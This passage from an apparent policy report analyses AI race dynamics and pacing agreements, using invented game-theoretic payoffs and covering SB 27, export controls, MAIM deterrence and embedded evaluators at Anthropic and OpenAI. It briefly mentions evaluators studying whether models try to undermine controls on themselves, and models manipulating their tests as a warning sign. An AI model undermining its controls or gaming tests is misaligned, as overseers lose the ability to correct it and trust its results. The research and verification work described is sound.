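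Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. They think it might gain about a year, on a quite optimistic estimate. Their main objection is that both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Better training methods keep making smaller models more capable, so a company could do its research with models just below that threshold. Companies could also let start-ups do the research and then benefit from the results.

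The penalties may also be too small. California's attorney general could seek a court order and daily fines for each violation. Each fine could be up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, but legislators have not yet set the percentage. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year. That would hurt a developer that spends just over $1 billion a year, the threshold for the limits, but hardly one valued at $2 trillion. For the leading companies, the percentage could decide whether racing is still profitable. Independent checks of how companies divide their computing power would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the limits, so a company that cheated would also have a fair chance of escaping the fine.

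In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill but says he would not have a year earlier, because he would have worried too much about poor or overly aggressive implementation. He now considers the danger urgent enough to accept that risk.

Congress could also override California. The draft Great American AI Act would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. One national rule would be easier for companies to follow than fifty state ones, and it would bind rivals in every state equally. But if Congress blocked state limits without setting its own, companies that held back would lose their protection.

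### Bringing outsiders in

Neither California nor federal law can make Chinese developers slow down at home. Amodei would combine domestic rules with strict controls on exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China. He would also stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, protect model weights against theft and crack down on distillation. These measures would reduce what China gains by racing while American companies hold back.

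Export controls would give China a reason to join a limit only if joining brought some relief from them. Suppose an outsider gets 5 by racing while the members of a pact hold back, and 4 by joining them. A trade penalty of 1.5 lowers the payoff for racing to 3.5, so the outsider does better to join. But if the penalty continues after it joins, it gets only 2.5 as a member, which is less than the 3.5 it gets by racing, so it stays out. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked as an incentive because a country could escape them by joining. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while, as he put it in November, "holding the line on export controls". That may preserve an American lead, but it gives China no way to end the controls by cooperating.

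Congress could also pass a law whose limits took effect only when China adopted comparable ones, and China could do the same. Neither country would then have to slow down first. As with any conditional promise, they would have to agree on what counted as comparable and find a way to confirm it.

### Sharing the gains from restraint

Rivals can also lower the temptation to race by agreeing to share what a racer gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a party that races alone must give 1.5 of its payoff to the party that held back. The racer gets 3.5 instead of 5, and the other party gets 1.5 instead of 0. Racing alone is then worse than joint restraint, and the trust threshold is 50%, the same as with a penalty of 1.5. If the transfer is above 2, holding back is better whatever the other party does.

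Unlike a fine, the transfer compensates the party that held back, and it requires no payment when both race. But it still needs an enforcer, because a company or state that has just won the race may refuse to pay. The parties can reduce that risk by sharing continuously, for example through access to computing power or stakes in each other's companies, so nobody has to collect a large debt from the winner. Stakes between competitors would raise antitrust problems, however.

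Rewards for restraint have the same cutoffs. A government that gives 1.5 to each company that holds back creates an assurance game, and one that gives more than 2 removes the need for trust. But the government has to pay a reward every time it works, whereas a penalty that works is never paid. The Montreal Protocol used both penalties and rewards. It restricted trade with countries outside the agreement and, from the early 1990s, had a fund that helped developing countries meet the cost of compliance.

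### Deterrence between states

No government can fine the United States or China for racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage can deter them instead. A state that tried to monopolise superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with strikes on its data centres. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the situation between the great powers. To make this deterrence more stable, they wanted states to make clear what would provoke an attack and to build data centres far from cities.

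Critics, including analysts at the think tank RAND and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a rival may not know when an AI project is dangerously close to superintelligence. Developers can spread their work over many sites and rebuild after an attack, so sabotage may only delay them. An attacker also has to strike before the danger is certain, which makes mistakes and escalation more likely.

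An example with invented payoffs shows when B's threat to attack would be credible. Suppose A races while B holds back, so A gets 5 and B gets 0. If B attacks and no war follows, A loses its lead and each gets 2. If war follows, each gets −10. B gains by attacking only if the risk of war is below about 17%. Above that, B does better to accept A's lead, so A can ignore the threat.

If the risk of war is 10%, an attack leaves each side with 0.8 on average. A then does better to hold back as long as it sees more than a 24% chance that B will attack, so the threat can work even if A isn't sure B will carry it out. But B may also mistake a new data centre for the start of a race and attack while A is holding back, which could start a war.

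## Can verification take the place of trust?

Verification is any way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. It replaces some of the guesswork between rivals with evidence. A state that mistakes a new data centre for the start of a race is guessing, and so is a company that races because it suspects its rival of cheating.

Suppose A and B agree to hold back, with the payoffs of the first table in the running example. If one of them secretly races, the other finds out with probability d, early enough to race too, and each then gets 2. A party that holds back against a racer now gets 2d on average instead of 0. A party that races against one that holds back gets 3 − d instead of 3. If p is A's trust in B, holding back is worthwhile when

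4p + 2d(1 − p) ≥ (3 − d)p + 2(1 − p),

so the trust threshold is 2(1 − d)/(3 − d). With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, it is 2(1 − d)/(1 + d), as long as d is at least 1/3.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Threshold in the assurance game | Threshold in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | no level is enough |
| 25% | 55% | no level is enough |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 75% | 22% | 29% |
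| 90% | 10% | 11% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% |

If each side has more than a one-in-three chance of catching the other cheating, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, even without a court or regulator. Mutual checking makes A more willing to comply because it protects A if B cheats and makes cheating less attractive to A. In the assurance game, a 50% chance of detection lowers how confident A must be that B will comply to 40% if both sides can check, but only to 50% if A alone can.

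These figures hold only if the evidence arrives early enough for the other party to respond. Fudenberg and Koh found a limit to how long a rival's progress can stay hidden for the same reason. Suppose A has a 90% chance of catching B, but so late that racing recovers only half of what A would otherwise lose. A then gets 1 instead of 2, and B keeps 2.5. The threshold is 43%, so a 90% chance of catching B late helps slightly less than a 50% chance of catching B in time.

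False alarms do a different kind of harm. Suppose verification catches 90% of violations in time, but also has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm that starts a race between two honest parties. The false alarms raise the threshold by only about one percentage point, but they destroy one in ten agreements between honest parties.

### What would inspectors have to check?

Some parts of AI development are visible from space, while others leave few traces outside a company's own computers.

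| What to check | Main methods | How ready they are |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Sales records, registers of owners, security features in the chips | Records exist but are incomplete, and many chip features need more work |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, inspections | Usable now, if governments admit inspectors |
| Large training runs | Computing records, monitoring devices attached to chips | Inspectors could study records now, but the devices need development and testing |
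| AI used to improve AI | Access to staff, experiments and internal data | METR tried this at Anthropic in 2026, and its estimates were uncertain |
| Models in internal use | Tests and monitoring records from inside the company | Outside assessors are piloting this at OpenAI |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but that inspectors with enough access could often substitute for them, for example by visiting data centres. A government that wants an agreement soon therefore does not have to wait for those methods, but it does have to let foreign inspectors into buildings that it may consider vital to its security.

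Another review, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describes six layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices that monitor the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Many of these technologies still had to be built, or tested against a determined opponent. The review, which drew on 18 expert interviews, found that researchers had yet to examine many practical questions in detail.

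Combining verification methods can achieve what no single method can. Three independent methods that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5%, which would lower the threshold in the assurance game from 40% to 12%. The second and third methods would add much less if all three depended on the same company's records.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics so that its conclusions would hold up in difficult conditions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where much of the team works, describes an ideal verification system as one that proves compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. It notes that a method good enough for road traffic data might be useless for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. AI research is more like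 the formula, because a rival who learned how a company trains its models could use the same techniques.

### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are the most advanced attempt to check what happens inside a company. Amodei called them the key step for making promises about pacing verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic gave the six team members company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

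Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic") that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can remove confidential information, but METR may disclose the removal and whether any finding depended on the removed information.

The terms of an earlier review were weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed part of the company's August report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut anything in it, though it cut nothing. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own internal report, so they saw little that the company had not chosen to write down.

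Better access came with heavier redaction. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI doing research and development accounted for most of the company's recent acceleration. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

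A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full version. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Writing for the company, White (2026) conceded in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to keep it from Parliament.

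Anthropic said that the missing information could accelerate other AI developers. That would hurt Anthropic's business, but it would also defeat the purpose of pacing, so even a company with no commercial motive might want to keep the information private. Byrne's proposal largely answers this objection, because a confidential reader independent of both Anthropic and METR could confirm that the evidence supports the conclusions without giving rivals the details.

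METR has also used its freedom to publish an unwelcome finding. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. A rival has more reason to believe an evaluator that sometimes disagrees with the company it evaluates.

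### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations instead of one. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the rules for all four.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | What OpenAI and each assessor agree the work needs |
| Main subject so far | How much AI speeds up research, and the company's reports on risk | Whether models misbehave, and whether safeguards and monitoring would catch them |
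| Redaction | Anthropic can remove confidential information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, sent six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

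Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also weakens one of the easiest ways to catch a violation, which is through an employee telling an outsider.

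Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from other AI safety researchers. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls only for an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

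For a pacing agreement, what assessors measure may matter more than how much access they have. None of OpenAI's assessors is assigned to measure how fast the company is advancing, so even if they all did excellent work, Anthropic could still be unsure of OpenAI's pace. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic comes much closer to what a rival would need to know. A pact between the two companies would require a similar study at OpenAI, repeated often enough to reveal a change of pace in time to respond.

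### Can a rival rely on these evaluators?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is not independent enough, it has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

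Money is less of a problem than in ordinary auditing, where the client pays the auditor. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. But METR cannot do the work without that access, so it still has a reason not to offend the companies that grant it.

Gyges's third objection is stronger against METR as a regulator than as a source of warnings. A bank supervisor has legal authority, while METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. But a verifier's main job is to tell others what it sees, and if Anthropic ended METR's access, rivals would notice and could treat that as a warning. The small number of staff is harder to dismiss, since six people can't follow everything in a large company. They would have to concentrate on the few decisions that determine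 its pace, such as how it divides its computing power.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Olson reports that some people with ties to Washington were considering starting their own evaluation organisations. More organisations would help if companies that distrust METR could use one they consider neutral.

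Each company could also choose who inspects its rival. OpenAI would have little reason to suspect that an evaluator it had picked was covering up for Anthropic. But Anthropic might not want to open its research to people its main competitor had chosen.

### When inspections reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this conflict explains much of the history of arms control. States often blame their failure to limit arms on the fear of secret cheating, but a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect its territory. With enough monitoring, they write, there would be "no need for trust". Yet states rarely make such deals, and the paper tries to explain why.

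Their explanation is that an inspection can reveal more than whether a state is keeping its word. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. An agreement must therefore be transparent enough to deter cheating but secure enough that the inspecting state does not exploit what it learns. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no agreement can work.

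In their model, a state can pay a cost k in each period to try to build new arms, and it succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects the attempt with probability τ. An agreement saves the two states S in total, successful arming gains the cheat G compared with being caught and punished, and δ is the weight that states give to the next period. An agreement that relies only on intelligence gathering from outside is possible when

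δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the most that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose δ is 0.95, S is 4, G is 10 and k is 0.2. If cheating succeeds 20% of the time in each period, a detection rate of 31% is enough. If it succeeds 40% of the time, the rate has to be 91%. As AI speeds up AI research, a developer that breaks an agreement gains ground faster, so monitoring that is adequate this year may not be next year.

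In the running example, the security problem can cancel out the benefit of inspections. Suppose inspections give each party a 50% chance of catching the other in time, which would lower the threshold from 67% to 40%. If they also reveal secrets worth an extra 2 to a party that races alone without being caught, the threshold goes back up to 67%, the same as without inspections.

Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This obstruction sustained suspicion and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful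 agreement of that time limited only the building of large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

Most Cold War arms agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself. But the superpowers accepted inspections when these would reveal little beyond compliance. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, where they could check what left the gates without touring the production lines.

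How hard an agreement is to verify depends on what it limits. Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs to be easier to check than a ban on turning that material into weapons, because production takes place in a few large plants while the later work is small, quick and easy to disguise. Limits on chips and data centres resemble the first ban, while limits on AI research resemble the second, because the same computers can train a new model or serve customers, and checking which they are doing could expose a company's most valuable secrets. Governments may find it easier to agree to limit how much computing power each side has than what each side does with it, although the use is closer to what worries Amodei.

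### The test-ban talks of 1963

In the negotiations that followed Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, the main difficulty was verifying a ban on underground tests. American and Soviet instruments could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and probably in space. But they could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

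The United States had once asked for about 20 inspections a year and had come down to seven by early 1963. The Soviet Union offered two or three. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, saw inspections as a cover for espionage, and he later withdrew even that offer. The Limited Test Ban Treaty therefore did not ban underground tests and needed no inspections.

A gap of four inspections a year could have made a difference to the chance of catching secret tests. Suppose there were 70 suspicious tremors a year (an invented figure), inspectors chose sites at random, and an inspection always recognised a test. Seven visits would have a 10% chance of finding a single secret test, and three visits a 4% chance. But a government that wanted to develop new weapons would need a series of tests. If ten were hidden among the tremors, seven visits would have a 68% chance of finding at least one, and three visits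 a 37% chance. In the assurance game, if the discovery came in time, these rates would correspond to trust thresholds of 28% and 48%.

Fear of espionage alone does not explain why the talks failed, since three inspections would also have let foreigners in. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and many senators thought that even seven inspections were too few. Coe and Vaynman argue that such domestic quarrels mostly result from the trade-off, because hawks would have less to object to if each side could safely allow thorough inspections.

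The partial ban succeeded in what it covered, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for more than 25 years. An AI agreement that limited only what satellites can see might similarly lead companies to put more effort into research that needs fewer chips. Better instruments eventually removed much of the need for inspectors. The monitoring network set up for the test-ban treaty of 1996 detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Research on verification could likewise allow future AI agreements to cover more, with less intrusion.

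### Can Washington and Beijing agree without trust?

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the two countries can use verification in place of trust. Wagman doubts that they will soon agree on privacy, censorship or military AI. But neither gains from losing control of AI that can copy itself, improve itself or help someone build a biological weapon.

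She wants the two governments to agree in advance on warning signs rather than set a permanent speed limit. These signs could include a rapid increase in the AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both sides would slow or pause specified work before anyone reached it. She thinks perfect verification is impossible, so she aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly".

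She is right that goodwill isn't necessary, since a government can detest its rival and still expect it to hold back. But if detection is imperfect, the threshold stays above zero. With a 90% chance of timely detection, each side must still believe there is at least about a 10% chance that the other will hold back. A government that was sure its rival would cheat would not meet even this modest requirement.

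A penalty could remove even that requirement. If a party caught breaking the agreement loses an extra 0.23, and detection works 90% of the time, holding back is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to race. If detection works 50% of the time, the penalty has to be above 2. This supports Wagman's emphasis on making cheaters worse off. But somebody would have to impose the penalty on the United States or China, and each would have to believe that it would be imposed.

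The 90% also depends on other kinds of trust. Suppose Washington thinks the inspectors are 90% likely to be honest and competent, their instruments 90% likely to reveal a violation, and its own government 90% likely to respond in time. If these chances are independent, the overall chance of detection and response is 73%, and Washington needs 24% trust in Beijing. If each chance is only 70%, the overall chance is 34% and Washington needs about 49% trust. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, it would need 98%.

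Inspectors would have to rely heavily on their own judgment to assess the first warning sign on Wagman's list. METR had employee-like access at Anthropic, and the company cooperated, but METR was still significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of the most informative evidence. American and Chinese officials would have to agree on a conclusion with weaker access, while each side suspected the other of wanting a pause at a convenient moment. A jump in computing power would be easier to agree on, because both sides could count chips or measure electricity use.

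Wagman points out that evaluators inside a company solve the problem there, but not between rival states. Beijing would have no obvious reason to believe an American non-profit about an American company. Joint teams or inspectors from a third country might be more convincing, but they would raise the problem of secrecy again, since both governments treat advanced AI as a matter of national security.

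Even clear evidence of a violation may not lead to a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty on medium-range missiles, but did not leave it until 2019. A similar delay would make almost any AI agreement worthless to the side that complied.

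The two governments could reduce this risk by deciding beforehand how, and how soon, each may respond to a specified violation. They would also need to leave time for an explanation, perhaps through the planned channel for AI incidents, so that a mistaken reading did not start a race. A longer wait would clear up more false alarms but also give a real cheat more time to get ahead.
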